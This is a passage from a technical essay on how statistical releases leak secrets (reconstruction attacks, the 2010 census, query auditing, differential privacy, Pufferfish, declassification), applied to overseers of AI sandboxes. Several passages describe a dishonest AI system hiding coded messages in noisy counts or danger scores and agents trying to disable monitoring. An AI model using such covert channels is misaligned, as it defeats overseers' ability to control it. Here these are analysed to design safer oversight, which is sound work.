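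An example with 10,000 records shows why any list that fits the answers must be nearly right. Suppose that no answer is off by more than 5 and that a candidate list has 1,000 wrong bits. A random subset includes about half of the wrong bits. Some raise the candidate's count and others lower it, so it typically differs from the true count by about half the square root of 1,000, or 16. Two counts within 5 of the same answer can differ by at most 10, so about half of all random questions rule this candidate out. After 20,000 questions, the chance that it still fits is roughly 1 in 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰. There are only 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible lists, so any list that fits every answer is almost certainly at least 90% correct.

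An analyst would hardly notice an error of 5 in answers in the thousands. If half of the records are ones, chance alone would make a count over 10,000 comparable records vary by about 50. An error large enough to protect the records has to be about as large as this chance variation, and it has to grow with the number of questions. A reader with unlimited time who could ask about all 2ⁿ subsets of n records could recover most of them even if the errors were a small fraction of n.

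Dwork and Yekhanin cut the number of questions to n, chosen in advance, and the computation to a few seconds for databases of ordinary size. Their second attack uses questions that give different records different weights, and it succeeds even if just under half of the answers are arbitrary, provided the rest are very accurate. No attack is guaranteed to succeed once half are arbitrary, because a reader learns nothing about any record if the database answers half of the questions truthfully and the other half as if every bit were reversed.

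For an overseer's dashboard, the risk of revealing single records depends as much on the number of different questions answered as on the accuracy of each answer. Differential privacy, a method that adds noise and accounts for both, came out of this work.

### The 2010 census

The US Census Bureau attacked its own tables to test whether reconstruction works on real ones. It had published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many of them for single census blocks, the smallest areas on its maps, which can have just one inhabitant. The Bureau had swapped some households between areas and still treated the resulting individual records as confidential, but it released block-level tables made from those records with no further protection.

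Combining the tables can reveal individual records. For example, one table might show that a block has three residents: a man and a woman in their thirties and a woman in her sixties. A second table, covering only Asian residents, lists one woman in her sixties. A third shows that the other two residents are White. Together, the tables give each resident's sex, age group and race. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, did this for the whole country, using 34 of the 180 sets of tables to rebuild each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity.

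In 70% of blocks, every rebuilt record matched the confidential file when ages were grouped into 38 ranges. An attacker could confirm this from the published tables alone. Because small blocks are the easiest to rebuild, these blocks hold only 97 million of the population of 309 million.

A rebuilt record has no name on it, and the dispute is mostly about whether an attacker could add one. The Census Bureau's earlier experiments matched rebuilt records to lists of names and addresses. The most quoted result, explained in the statistics blog post *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021), is that the match would correctly identify about 180 million people, or 58% of the population. That result assumes the attacker already has the names and addresses in the Bureau's own confidential file, which few attackers would have.

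Critics made three objections:

- Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each would attach different names to the records.
- Ruggles and Van Riper, in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, argued that luck explains many of the matches. Most blocks are so uniform that giving everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity is right 77.8% of the time.
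- Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, got comparable results with simple statistical inference. He called his method a "non-attack", because drawing such inferences is what census data are for.

The later analysis by Abowd and colleagues answers much of this, though for far fewer than 180 million people. The objection about multiple reconstructions does not apply to blocks where the attacker can confirm that the rebuilt records are right, but it still applies elsewhere. To test whether luck could explain the results, the researchers looked at people whose race and ethnicity differ from the most common combination on their block, so that guessing the common combination is always wrong. The perfectly rebuilt blocks had 3.4 million such people whose age and sex also made them stand out, and the attack inferred their race and ethnicity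 with 95% accuracy. That accuracy cannot be luck, and it is hard to call it ordinary inference about a neighbourhood, because such inference would give the wrong answer for these people.

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census. On 4 June 2026, the US Secretary of Commerce banned the Bureau from adding noise to its publications. The order leaves the Bureau mainly with "coarsening", which means rounding, grouping and giving ranges, according to Dwork's post *An American privacy emergency* (2026), which other leading researchers in the field co-signed. The Bureau may withhold figures only as a last resort.

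Her example shows how grouping fails. A county has two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The first town's brewery and the second town's bottler are publicly owned. To avoid publishing any single firm's headcount, the Bureau publishes five totals that each cover two firms: one for each town, one for the county's breweries, one for its bottlers and one for the publicly owned firms. The first four alone do not reveal any firm's headcount, but with the fifth, a reader can work out all of them. Adding the publicly owned firms' total to the first town's total and subtracting the bottlers' total gives twice the headcount of the first town's brewery. Subtraction then gives the other three headcounts. The alternative is to publish less. According to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026), Bureau officials have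 conceded that the order will make some data impossible to publish.

Data from AI projects is more likely to resemble a county's statistics than a whole country's. A table of sandboxed runs by model, task and outcome has few records per cell, and many readers already know some of those records because their own team did the work.

### When a refusal is an answer

A system that checks each question and refuses the revealing ones can still leak information if its refusals depend on the secret data. Shmatikov's university lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give an example by Kobbi Nissim. A database holds three secret numbers. The reader asks for their sum and gets 15, then asks for the largest and gets a refusal. The largest number would reveal an individual value only if all three were equal, so the reader learns from the refusal that each number is 5.

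In another of Nissim's examples, the secret numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the system refuses any answer that would reveal one of them to within 1. It refuses to give the sum of the first two. The reader can infer that both are close to 0 or both close to 100, because the sum would reveal them that precisely only in those cases. The system then gives the sum of the second and third as 50. The second number therefore can't be near 100, so the first two lie between 0 and 1 and the third between 49 and 50.

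Kenthapadi's thesis, *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, reports that some earlier systems for checking questions overlooked this, and that an attacker could use them to expose a large fraction of the people in the data. The dominance rule has a similar flaw. Readers can infer from a blank in a table that one contributor probably accounts for most of the total. If the sandbox withheld a batch's average score whenever a single design dominated it, the blank might reveal which batch contains the dangerous design.

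In 2005, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a fix called simulatable auditing. The system decides whether to refuse a question before it looks at the data, using only that question and the earlier questions and answers. The reader has the same information and could predict every refusal, so the reader learns nothing new from a refusal.

In the first example, the simulatable system checks whether any three numbers with the known sum of 15 are such that giving the largest would reveal all three. Three fives are, so it refuses, even if the actual numbers are 3, 4 and 8. It therefore refuses many harmless questions. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes another approach, which works out what each refusal reveals and takes that into account when judging later questions.

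For a sandbox, the simplest version is to fix the list of permitted statistics before the work starts. Withholding a per-design score reveals nothing if the project always withholds them, but it does reveal something if the project withholds them only "where necessary". A redaction also reveals something if the policy leaves most reports untouched.

### Refusing or lying

A system could also lie instead of refusing. Researchers in controlled query evaluation, who study databases that protect a stated list of secrets from a reader who reasons perfectly, have compared lying with refusing. A refusing system must refuse whether or not the true answer is harmful, for the reason Nissim's examples show. If a reader asks "Is it design 7?", the system must decline even though the answer is almost certainly a harmless "no". A lying system can answer "no" every time, because the reader can't tell which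 "no" is false.

Lies have to stay consistent, however. Everyone knows that exactly one of the 1,024 designs is dangerous, so a system that denies it of each design in turn eventually contradicts that fact and reveals that it lies. More generally, if two statements are both secret, a lying system must also hide that at least one of them is true. Otherwise it will eventually have to deny both after admitting that one is true. A refusing system can admit that the dangerous design is in this week's batch and then decline to answer every later question. Biskup and Bonatti later combined the methods, so that the system lies where a lie is safe and refuses only where the truth and the lie would both reveal a secret.

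Lying to an overseer has a more basic problem. Overseers who know that some answers are false have reason to doubt the reassuring ones most, while a refusal at least shows them what information they lack.

Both methods also depend on what the designers count as a leak. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* criticises systems that protect only against exact reconstruction of the sensitive data. If only exact reconstruction counts as a leak, an answer that cut the 1,024 designs to 32 would be considered safe, even though the expert from the earlier example could test all 32.

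### Scores on a hidden test set

The same problem arises when AI developers compete on a benchmark, a standard test whose answers, or labels, the organiser keeps hidden. Each score is a statistic about those labels. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no questions and the organiser reports the exact percentage correct. A competitor can submit any set of answers, then change one and resubmit. The score rises if the new answer is right and falls if the old one was. Repeating this for each question reveals every label in about 1,000 submissions.

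A competitor with fewer attempts can do better by guessing. The competitor submits 200 sets of random answers, reverses every answer in any set that scores below half, and then takes the majority answer to each question. Each answer in a set that scores above half has a slightly better than even chance of being right, by about 1.3 percentage points on average, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. The combined answers score about 64%, and with 1,000 random sets they would score about 79%. The competitor never reads the questions, and the method would do no better than chance on new ones.

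Rounding the scores does little to stop a determined competitor, because Dinur and Nissim's analysis applies here. For 1,000 labels, the square root of n is about 32, or 3 percentage points. With enough submissions, a competitor can overcome errors much smaller than that. Errors of 3 points would hide the score differences that most competitors care about.

Honest competitors can unintentionally cause the same damage. A team that keeps whichever change raises its score gradually fits its system to the hidden labels, and the leaderboard, the public ranking of scores, becomes a less accurate measure of real ability.

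Blum and Hardt proposed a defence in *The Ladder* (2015). Their algorithm stores the best score so far. If a new submission beats it by more than a set step, the algorithm reports the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the old one. They proved that the reported best score stays close to the best submission's true performance. The error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of test questions and grows only very slowly with the number of submissions, even if competitors choose each one in light of earlier results.

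With a step of 5 percentage points and a starting score of 50%, a random set of answers has less than one chance in a thousand of moving the leaderboard. All 200 random sets would usually get the same reply, so the majority vote would have no score differences to use. But an honest team that improves by 3 points also gets that reply. Blum and Hardt therefore also gave a version that sets the step from the data, by testing whether an improvement is statistically significant.

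Organisers of recent benchmarks mostly rely on simpler measures. Kaggle, a platform for machine learning contests, limits daily submissions. It shows scores on one part of the hidden data while a contest runs and decides the final ranking on another. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs contests on visual reasoning puzzles, adopted a similar split after repeated use had weakened its first benchmark. According to its report on the 2024 contest, four contests had used the same 100 hidden tasks, and competitors had received roughly 10,000 scores on them. The next benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, has one hidden set for scores during the contest and another for the final ranking.

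The foundation calls the first of these sets "semi-private" because it also uses that set to test commercial models that run on their developers' computers. Those developers could in principle record the questions. Limiting what the scores reveal does not prevent this, so the organiser has to run the model on its own machines or replace the questions regularly.

A split delays the leak through scores but does not remove it, since each final ranking also reveals a little about the second set. The Ladder gives a firmer limit, which can be calculated with the counting method used for the weekly reports. The announced score can rise from 50% at most ten times in steps of 5 points. Over 200 submissions, that allows about 2⁵⁵ possible sequences of replies, so the leaderboard reveals at most 55 bits about the 1,000 labels. Exact scores could carry up to 1,993 bits. A loss of 55 bits is small for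 a benchmark, but it would be too much for a sandbox that scored outsiders' guesses about the dangerous design, because that secret is only 10 bits long.

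## What added noise protects, and what it does not

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what a reader sees. It adds random noise to each answer and keeps a running total of how much the answers could reveal. Its inventors designed it for databases about people, where the secret is usually something about one person. In a sandbox, the secret is often a finding that hundreds of records may support.

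### One record more or less

Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, states the definition for two databases, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them has an extra record. A randomised program K is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs:

Pr[K(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) is in S]

Adding or removing one record can make any output at most e^ε times as likely. The database's owner chooses ε (epsilon), and smaller values give more protection. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.105, so one record can raise an output's probability by at most 10.5%. At ε = 5 the factor is about 148. At ε = 0 the output could not depend on the data at all, which is noninterference. Many systems use a looser version that adds a tiny probability δ (delta), such as one in a million, to this limit.

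The only probabilities in the formula come from the program's random choices, so the guarantee holds whatever the reader knows, including every other record in the database. The guarantee also rules out releasing exact statistics. An exact count of 384 is certain if the database has 384 matching records and impossible if it has 383, and no value of ε allows that difference.

### Noise on the weekly count

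The simplest way to meet the definition is the Laplace mechanism. The program adds a random number to the answer, and the number's typical size is the answer's sensitivity (the most that one record can change the answer) divided by ε.

Adding or removing one design changes the count of screened designs by 1, so at ε = 0.1 the noise has a scale of 10. The program draws a number x, positive or negative, with a probability density proportional to e^(−|x|/10), and adds it to the count. If the true count is 384, the reported count might be 391 or 375. Half of the reported counts fall within 7 of the true count, and 95% fall within 30.

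To see why this meets the definition, suppose the reported number is 390. That is 6 away from a true count of 384 and 7 away from a true count of 383, so a true count of 384 is e^(−6/10) ÷ e^(−7/10) = e^0.1 times as likely to produce 390 as a true count of 383. For any reported number, the distances to two neighbouring counts differ by at most 1, so the ratio never exceeds e^0.1.

The average danger score needs more noise because each design is scored from 0 to 10 and can change the total by up to 10. The noise added to the total has a scale of 100, which shifts the average by about 0.26 when there are 384 designs. With only 20 test runs, the same noise would shift the average by about 5, half the range of the scores. It hides a single record equally well in both groups, but the average is usable only for the larger one.

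### Adding up a year of releases

*Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) lists post-processing and composition among the basic properties of differential privacy. Post-processing means that nothing anyone does to a noisy output can weaken the privacy guarantee, as long as they don't go back to the data. Overseers can therefore round a noisy count, plot it, or have a language model write about it.

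Composition means that the ε values of successive releases add up. Suppose the project releases a noisy running count every week of a 52-week screening, each at ε = 0.1. A design screened in the first week affects all 52 counts, so its total ε is 5.2. Since e^5.2 is about 181, the year's reports could be up to 181 times as likely if that design was on the list as if it was not. A reader who began with even odds could end up 99.5% sure that the design was on the list.

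Readers can defeat added noise by averaging repeated reports. If the screening stopped at 384 designs and the project kept publishing the count with fresh noise each time, the average of 52 reports would typically be within about 2 of the true count.

The project can avoid most of this privacy loss by publishing the number of *new* designs each week. Each design then affects only one count, so its total privacy loss stays at 0.1 for the whole year. But anyone who wants the running total has to add up 52 noisy counts, and the error in the sum grows to around 100.

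Simple addition is also too pessimistic for long series, because it assumes that the noise exposes the same record as much as possible every time. Tighter accounting methods allow for how unlikely that is. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses one called zero-concentrated differential privacy and gives a formula for converting its results to ε. With a δ of one in 100,000, that formula gives a total ε of about 3.3 for the 52 releases instead of 5.2, which lowers the ratio from 181 to about 26. The gain grows with the number of releases. For 520 releases, the total is 12.6 instead of 52, but for only ten, simple addition gives the lower figure.

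The privacy budget is the largest total privacy loss that an owner will accept, and the owner has to stop answering queries once it runs out. Dwork calls the choice of ε "a social question" and doesn't offer a correct value. She says research in the field aims to postpone the point at which too many accurate answers destroy privacy.

### A finding that hundreds of runs share

Dwork illustrates the limits of differential privacy's promise with a smoker named Mary, whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums would have risen even if her record had not been in the study, so differential privacy does not prevent the increase. It isn't meant to, because such conclusions are the point of medical research. The finding also leads Mary to join a programme to stop smoking.

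When content is hazardous, revealing the overall conclusion can itself cause harm. Suppose a sandbox holds 1,000 runs in which an AI system looks for ways to make a dangerous process work, and 400 of them record that the same shortcut succeeds. The overseers receive a noisy count for each method at ε = 0.1, and the count for the shortcut is 393. Nobody can tell whether run 212 was one of the 400, but every reader learns that the shortcut works. They would have learned this without run 212 too, so the release satisfies the definition of differential privacy.

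Differential privacy gives some protection to groups of records, but it weakens as the group grows. A program that is ε-differentially private for one record is kε-differentially private for any k records together. For 400 runs at ε = 0.1, the total is 40, so the guarantee allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of up to e^40, which is more than 10¹⁷. To hide all 400 runs as well as the noisy count hides one, the project would need ε = 0.00025 per run. The noise would then have a scale of 4,000, on a count that cannot exceed 1,000.

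The same weakness allows a covert channel. A dishonest AI system that controls all 1,000 runs can decide how many of them to label with a given method. If it picks a multiple of 60, from 0 to 960, an outside partner can read the choice correctly at least 95% of the time despite the noise. A single count can therefore carry one of 17 possible messages, or just over 4 bits.

The identity of the one dangerous design among 1,024 depends on far fewer records, so noise protects it better at first. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the definition in which one record's contents change, instead of a record appearing or disappearing. Moving the danger from design 7 to design 8 changes two records, so a report at ε = 0.1 can raise a reader's chance of guessing the design by a factor of at most e^0.2, or 1.22. This limit holds for every report the reader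 might receive, while the limit from counting possible outputs holds only on average. But after 52 reports the limit is e^10.4, or about 33,000. Since a factor of 1,024 is enough for certainty, the guarantee for the whole year no longer protects the design.

### Why some assumptions are necessary

Removing one record may not remove the information in it. Bai and colleagues give the example of a medical database that includes a person with an infectious disease. Deleting that person's record leaves the records of relatives they infected, which are strong clues that the person had the disease. AI runs can be linked in the same way. If later runs start from an earlier run's notes, deleting the earlier run leaves its contents in the later ones.

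One could treat all linked records as a group, but if every record might be linked to every other, the group is the entire database. The output would then have to look much the same whether the database was full or empty.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala (2014), in *Pufferfish*, build on their 2011 "no free lunch" argument that no method can give useful answers and also protect against readers with arbitrary knowledge and beliefs. If a reader believed that a table must contain either Bob's record and no cancer patients, or 10,000 cancer patients and no record of Bob, even a rough count of cancer patients would reveal whether Bob was in it. To protect Bob from that reader, the count would have to be equally likely to come from either table, so nobody could use it to estimate the number of patients. Anyone who wants to release something useful therefore has to rule out some readers' beliefs as unrealistic.

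Defenders of differential privacy can answer that a reader with such odd beliefs learns about Bob from the state of the world, as Mary's insurer did, and that Bob's record did not cause the harm. This is a reasonable answer for medical research, where the data owner wants to publish general facts and only has to ensure that taking part doesn't hurt anyone. It doesn't help a sandbox owner who wants to keep a general fact secret.

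### Naming the secret

Kifer and Machanavajjhala's Pufferfish framework lets the owner say what the secret is. The owner specifies three things:

- potential secrets, which are statements that could do harm if a reader learned whether they were true;
- pairs of these statements that readers must not be able to tell apart;
- a set of assumptions about how the data arose, each standing for the beliefs of one possible reader.

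A program then satisfies Pufferfish privacy if, for every pair of secrets A and B (in either order), every possible output and every set of beliefs in which both secrets are possible:

Pr[output, given A and those beliefs] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output, given B and those beliefs]

If a reader initially thinks A is three times as likely as B, any output at ε = 0.1 leaves them thinking A is between 2.7 and 3.3 times as likely. An owner can choose A and B selectively, for example to hide whether Bob has cancer or AIDS while still revealing that he is ill. The secret can also be a total, such as a company's sales to within 20,000 units, which ordinary differential privacy would not hide.

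For the sandbox with the shortcut, the owner could choose the pair "the shortcut works" and "the shortcut does not work". A count that would be about 400 in one case and near zero in the other fails at any reasonable ε, so the owner has to withhold it or add enough noise to hide the difference. Pufferfish is stricter than differential privacy about the finding but less strict about everything else. The owner could release exact statistics unrelated to the shortcut, such as the number of runs completed.

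The protection depends on the assumptions being right. Suppose the owner assumes that a run's length is unrelated to the shortcut and publishes the exact average length. If runs that find the shortcut finish early, a reader who knows this can infer from the average that the shortcut works. Kifer and Machanavajjhala want subject experts to supply the assumptions, and warn that leaving out a plausible set of beliefs produces a bad guarantee. This is hard for hazardous research, because the readers who matter most may know more about the hazard than the experts do.

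A second weakness appears when a program runs more than once. Bai and colleagues construct a program that leaks nothing on its first run but can reveal everything on later runs. In a version using the 1,024 designs, the owner wants to hide whether the dangerous design is in the first or second half of the list. The program prints that design's number and a decoy chosen at random from the other half, with the lower number first. A reader who sees "7 and 803" has learned nothing about which half the dangerous design is in, so the leakage is zero. If the program runs again and prints "7 and 611", the reader can tell that the dangerous design is number 7.

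Even the first output narrowed the possible designs from 1,024 to two. This was not a leak under Pufferfish because the only secret the owner had named was which half of the list contained the design.

Bai and colleagues prove that Pufferfish guarantees add up in the ordinary way only if the program also satisfies inequalities like those of differential privacy. They recommend starting with a differentially private program and adjusting its ε to suit the named secret and the assumptions. An owner who plans to issue weekly reports therefore still needs noise and a privacy budget.

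### Noise in reports on AI conversations

Developers have begun to apply differential privacy to text, mostly to learn how people use chatbots without reading their conversations. A conversation has no obvious sensitivity, since a single unusual one could change a written summary completely. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, describe a system from Google that solves this by turning conversations into counts before anything reaches the summary:

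1. A language model condenses each conversation to a sentence, and another program converts the sentence to a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. A noisy clustering algorithm finds the centres of groups of similar conversations, and each conversation joins the nearest one.
3. The system adds noise to each group's size and skips groups that appear too small.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining group, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common ones.
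5. A model writes the group's summary from those keywords alone.

The last model never sees a conversation, so the post-processing rule covers everything it writes. It cannot accidentally mention a striking detail from a conversation, and a malicious instruction hidden in one cannot make it do so. Clio, an earlier system from Anthropic, relies on minimum group sizes and instructions to models, and has no such formal guarantee.

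The fixed keyword list may do more than the noise to keep hazards out. A list of 200 general words can hardly describe a dangerous procedure, even if many conversations contain it. But the system can also build the list from the conversations, and then a hazardous term can get onto the list if it is common enough.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured how many of the topics found by a similar system without privacy protection also appeared in Urania's summaries. The ε totals below include 1 for the group sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

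| Total ε | Topics kept |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

Even an ε of 5, which allows a ratio of 148, removed most of the topics. The remaining summaries were also vaguer. When someone asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the system without protection summarized the conversation as "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania summarized it as "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A language model judge still preferred Urania's summaries 62–70% of the time. That preference is a reason to distrust the judge, because Liu and colleagues suspect that people would notice the missing detail.

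Google has since reported a much smaller ε. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images with Gemini, Google's chatbot. All the published statistics together have an ε of at most 0.04. Random sampling probably lowered ε a great deal, because readers cannot know whether a particular conversation was in the sample. For example, an analysis with an ε of 1 that uses a secret random 2% of the records has an ε of about 0.034 for the full set. A sandbox with 1,000 runs can't sample this way, since a 2% sample would contain only 20 runs.

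The 0.04 figure applies to one conversation. By the group rule, a person with 100 conversations in the data has a total of 4, which allows a ratio of 55. Liu and colleagues list protecting all of a user's conversations together as an open problem for Urania. The sandbox's owner must similarly decide whether a "record" is one action, one run, or everything a particular model did.

### Hardware that enforces the budget

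The guarantee protects little if the people who run the system can look at the raw data or ignore the budget. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that prevents both with trusted execution environments. These are protected areas of a processor that encrypt their memory and let outsiders verify which program they are running.

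A phone encrypts its data and attaches a policy that lists the programs allowed to process it and the required ε. A key service, which also runs in protected hardware, gives the decryption key only to those programs. Inside the protected hardware, a small language model labels each upload separately, for instance by the topic of a voice recording, and only noisy counts of the labels leave it. The key service also records how much of the budget each batch of data has used. An operator who restarted the service to reset that record would also destroy the keys and lose all access to the data. Public logs let outsiders check which software the system uses.

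For a sandbox, this combines input privacy with a limit on output. Cheu and colleagues note that the length of encrypted data, the timing of programs and their patterns of memory use can still leak information.

They also show how an apparently harmless setting can remove the protection that noise gives. The system has to limit how many categories one upload can count towards, and an analyst might want to set that limit from the data, say at the 83rd percentile of categories per upload. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether Alice's upload falls into one category or two. The attacker adds 82 fake uploads with one category and 17 with two. When the 100 uploads are sorted by number of categories, Alice's is the 83rd, so the limit equals her number of categories. The system therefore also adds noise when it chooses the limit.

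### A private table that answers questions

Urania's summaries describe themes, but analysts often want answers to specific questions. SHIP, which Chen and colleagues presented in October 2026, starts from a list of such questions. A model identifies the attributes needed to answer them, such as a patient's symptoms and the tests that doctors suggest. For each attribute, SHIP builds a tree of categories and subcategories. A model proposes categories from the records, and SHIP keeps those whose noisy counts pass a threshold. A second model adds categories from general knowledge, without using the records.

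After SHIP sorts every record into the tree, it measures how often categories occur together, adds noise to those measurements, and generates an artificial table that matches the noisy results. No row in the table is a real record. Analysts can query the table without limit and without further privacy loss, because every answer is post-processing of the table.

Chen and colleagues tested SHIP on WildChat, a public set of 838,000 chatbot conversations. Averaged over three values of ε, its accuracy on factual questions was 12.7 percentage points higher than that of the best competing private method. On broader questions, its lead was 9.0 points on a score that combines correctness and completeness. At ε = 1, it answered 63% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 45% for the best competitor and 6% for Urania. The comparison puts Urania at a disadvantage because it was built for exploring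 themes. SHIP may also have benefited because the reference answers used the same three-level structure as its categories.

SHIP's accuracy was slightly lower at ε = 10 than at ε = 1, so noise was apparently not its main limitation. SHIP did badly on questions about the order of events. When Chen and colleagues asked for the sequence of topics within conversations, the table contained too many short sequences and missed the long ones, because each long sequence was too rare to pass the threshold. Overseers of AI agents may care about these long, rare sequences, such as a failed task followed by a search for passwords and then an attempt to reach the internet.

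### Rare events and the overseer

Any system that discovers categories in private data needs to set a minimum number of records a category must appear in before it is released, because the name of a category that appears in only one record would reveal that record. Slides about Google's system, hosted by the computing association USENIX, illustrate this with labels for voice recordings, where "Reminder" and "Business Meeting" are common enough to release but "Alien encounter" apparently is not.

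The threshold can be high. Suppose that an agent tried to disable its own monitoring in 20 of 10,000 sandboxed runs, and that nobody had listed this behaviour in advance. Suppose also that the report selects keywords by the rule that Liu and colleagues use, with a δ of one in a million. The chance that the behaviour appears in the report then depends on ε as follows.

| Runs showing the behaviour | Chance at ε = 0.1 | Chance at ε = 1 |
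|---|---|---|
| 5 | under 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 18,000 | 99.8% |
| 50 | 1 in 770 | certain |
| 109 | about 1 in 2 | certain |

The losses may also be uneven. When Liu and colleagues tightened Urania's guarantee from a total ε of 17 to 14, the number of summaries fell by only 11%, but topic coverage fell by 36%. They suspect that the noisy clustering systematically drops certain kinds of conversation, though they couldn't identify which. An overseer reading such a report can't tell whether a topic is missing because it never came up or because the noise removed it.

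Overseers lose less information if they can name the behaviour beforehand. If a category is listed regardless of the data, its presence reveals nothing about them, so it needs no threshold. The overseers then receive a noisy count of, for example, attempts to disable monitoring, even if the true number is zero. With 20 attempts and ε = 1, the count will be between 17 and 23 about 95% of the time. At ε = 0.1, it could be negative, and the overseers could not distinguish 20 attempts from none. SHIP's second model partly automates this by suggesting categories that have too few records to be established from the data, but neither method helps with behaviour that nobody has imagined.

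Differential privacy with a small ε rules out a reliable alarm for a single event, however the categories are chosen. Suppose the weekly flag for the dangerous design must read "yes" at least 90% of the time when that design is in the batch. It then reads "no" at most 10% of the time. Removing the design's record can multiply the probability of "no" by at most e^ε, so at ε = 0.1 the flag reads "no" at most 11% of the time when the design is absent, and gives a false alarm at least 89% of the time. At ε = 1 the false alarm rate is still at least 73%. False alarms can become rare at ε = 5, but the guarantee then allows one record to change the probability of an output by a factor of 148. If the overseers need the flag, the project has to release it without enough noise to protect the record, and account for the bits it reveals.

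## Rules for deliberate release

Overseers who need the weekly flag have to accept that it reveals something about the dangerous design. Computer scientists call this kind of deliberate, rule-governed release declassification. Their work on it starts from the strictest rule, which forbids any such release.

### Why the flag breaks the strictest rule

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced this rule, called noninterference. SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, describes one part of a system as noninterfering with another if none of the first part's actions can influence what the second part later sees. Researchers who analyse programs use a version about data, in which a program is noninterfering if any two starting states with the same public data but different secrets lead to the same public outputs.

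We can apply this to the weekly report by comparing two sandboxes that differ only in which design is dangerous, number 7 in one and number 803 in the other. The count of screened designs is the same in both, so it passes. The flag fails because after the first 64 designs it is "yes" in one sandbox and "no" in the other. The average fails if the dangerous design's score stands out, and the paragraph fails if it includes any result that depends on the secret.

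Many ordinary programs fail too. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, give the examples of publishing an average salary, releasing information that a customer has paid for, and checking a password. Even a failed login reveals that one guess was wrong. Researchers in declassification study which of these violations a system should accept.

### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands sort the proposed rules by what information a program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when.

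A rule about *what* may be released divides the possible secrets into groups. The reader may learn which group contains the secret, but must not be able to tell the members of that group apart. At 64 designs a week, the flag eventually places the dangerous design in one of 16 batches, so a project could decide that its reports may reveal only the batch. It can test this by imagining that the dangerous design swaps places and scores with another in the same batch, and checking that no report would change. The flag and the average pass this test, but a paragraph that mentions the dangerous design's unusual feature fails because the other design may not have it.

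A rule about *who* names the people or programs that may release something. In one scheme that Sabelfeld and Sands describe, each piece of data is labeled with its owner's name, and only the owner can release it. The project's owner can approve the flag and the average in advance because a fixed program calculates them, but nobody can approve the wording of a free-text paragraph before it is written. If an AI model writes that paragraph and no one reviews it, the model controls what is released.

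A rule about *where* information may be released sends every release through one place. Results may go from the sandbox to the overseers only through a reporting program, so log files and error messages cannot carry results out, whatever they contain. This rule is easier to enforce than a judgement about content, but it does not limit what the reporting program lets through.

A rule about *when* makes a release depend on other events. A shop might release a software key only after payment, and a laboratory might describe a weakness only after a fix is available. One release can also rule out another. In an example from Sabelfeld and Sands, a system may release either an encrypted message or the one-time key that decrypts it, but not both. Similarly, the flag in the weekly report narrows the list to 64 designs only for a reader who knows the screening order, so a project could publish the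 flag and keep the order secret.

Some timing rules guarantee only that extracting the secret would take an attacker impractically long. They define "long" by how the time grows with the size of the secret, so the guarantee is no use when the secret has only 1,024 possible values.

### Laundering an approved average

Approving a release by name is not enough, because a program can change what the name refers to. Suppose a company allows a program to publish the average of three salaries. The program runs these steps:

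```
salary2 := salary1
salary3 := salary1
release average(salary1, salary2, salary3)
```

If the salaries are $50,000, $60,000 and $70,000, the true average is $60,000, but the program publishes $50,000, which is the first employee's salary. Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, call this a laundering attack because it uses an approved release to reveal more than anyone intended. Mantel and Reinhard (2007), in *Controlling the What and Where of Declassification in Language-Based Security*, give a shorter example in which a program that may release the sum of two secrets sets one of them to zero and then releases the sum, which now equals the other secret.

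Sabelfeld and Myers proposed a rule called delimited release to prevent this. The programmer marks the approved expressions, called escape hatches. Whenever two starting states differ only in their secrets and every escape hatch has the same value in both, the program's public outputs must also be the same.

The salary program fails this test. If a second company pays its first employee $70,000, its second $60,000 and its third $50,000, the average salary is $60,000 at both companies. A program that published the true average would give the same figure for both, but this one publishes $50,000 for the first company and $70,000 for the second.

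Delimited release would also catch a reporting program that overwrote a batch's danger scores with a coded message before averaging them. But it compares the output with the original scores, so it helps only if those scores were assigned honestly. If the suspected AI system assigned them, it can put the message in the scores from the beginning, and the reporting program will average them exactly as approved.

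An escape hatch can also permit more than it appears to. A hash function turns data into a fingerprint that is meant to be hard to reverse. Sabelfeld and Sands show that if a policy approves releasing a password's hash, delimited release also accepts a program that goes on to release the password itself, provided that no other password has the same hash. The definition ignores how hard the hash is to reverse, which is a serious flaw for long passwords because that difficulty is their only protection. Treating the hash as equivalent to the original data is more realistic for the design number, because anyone can hash all 1,024 possible numbers and see which one matches.

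### Keeping attackers from steering a release

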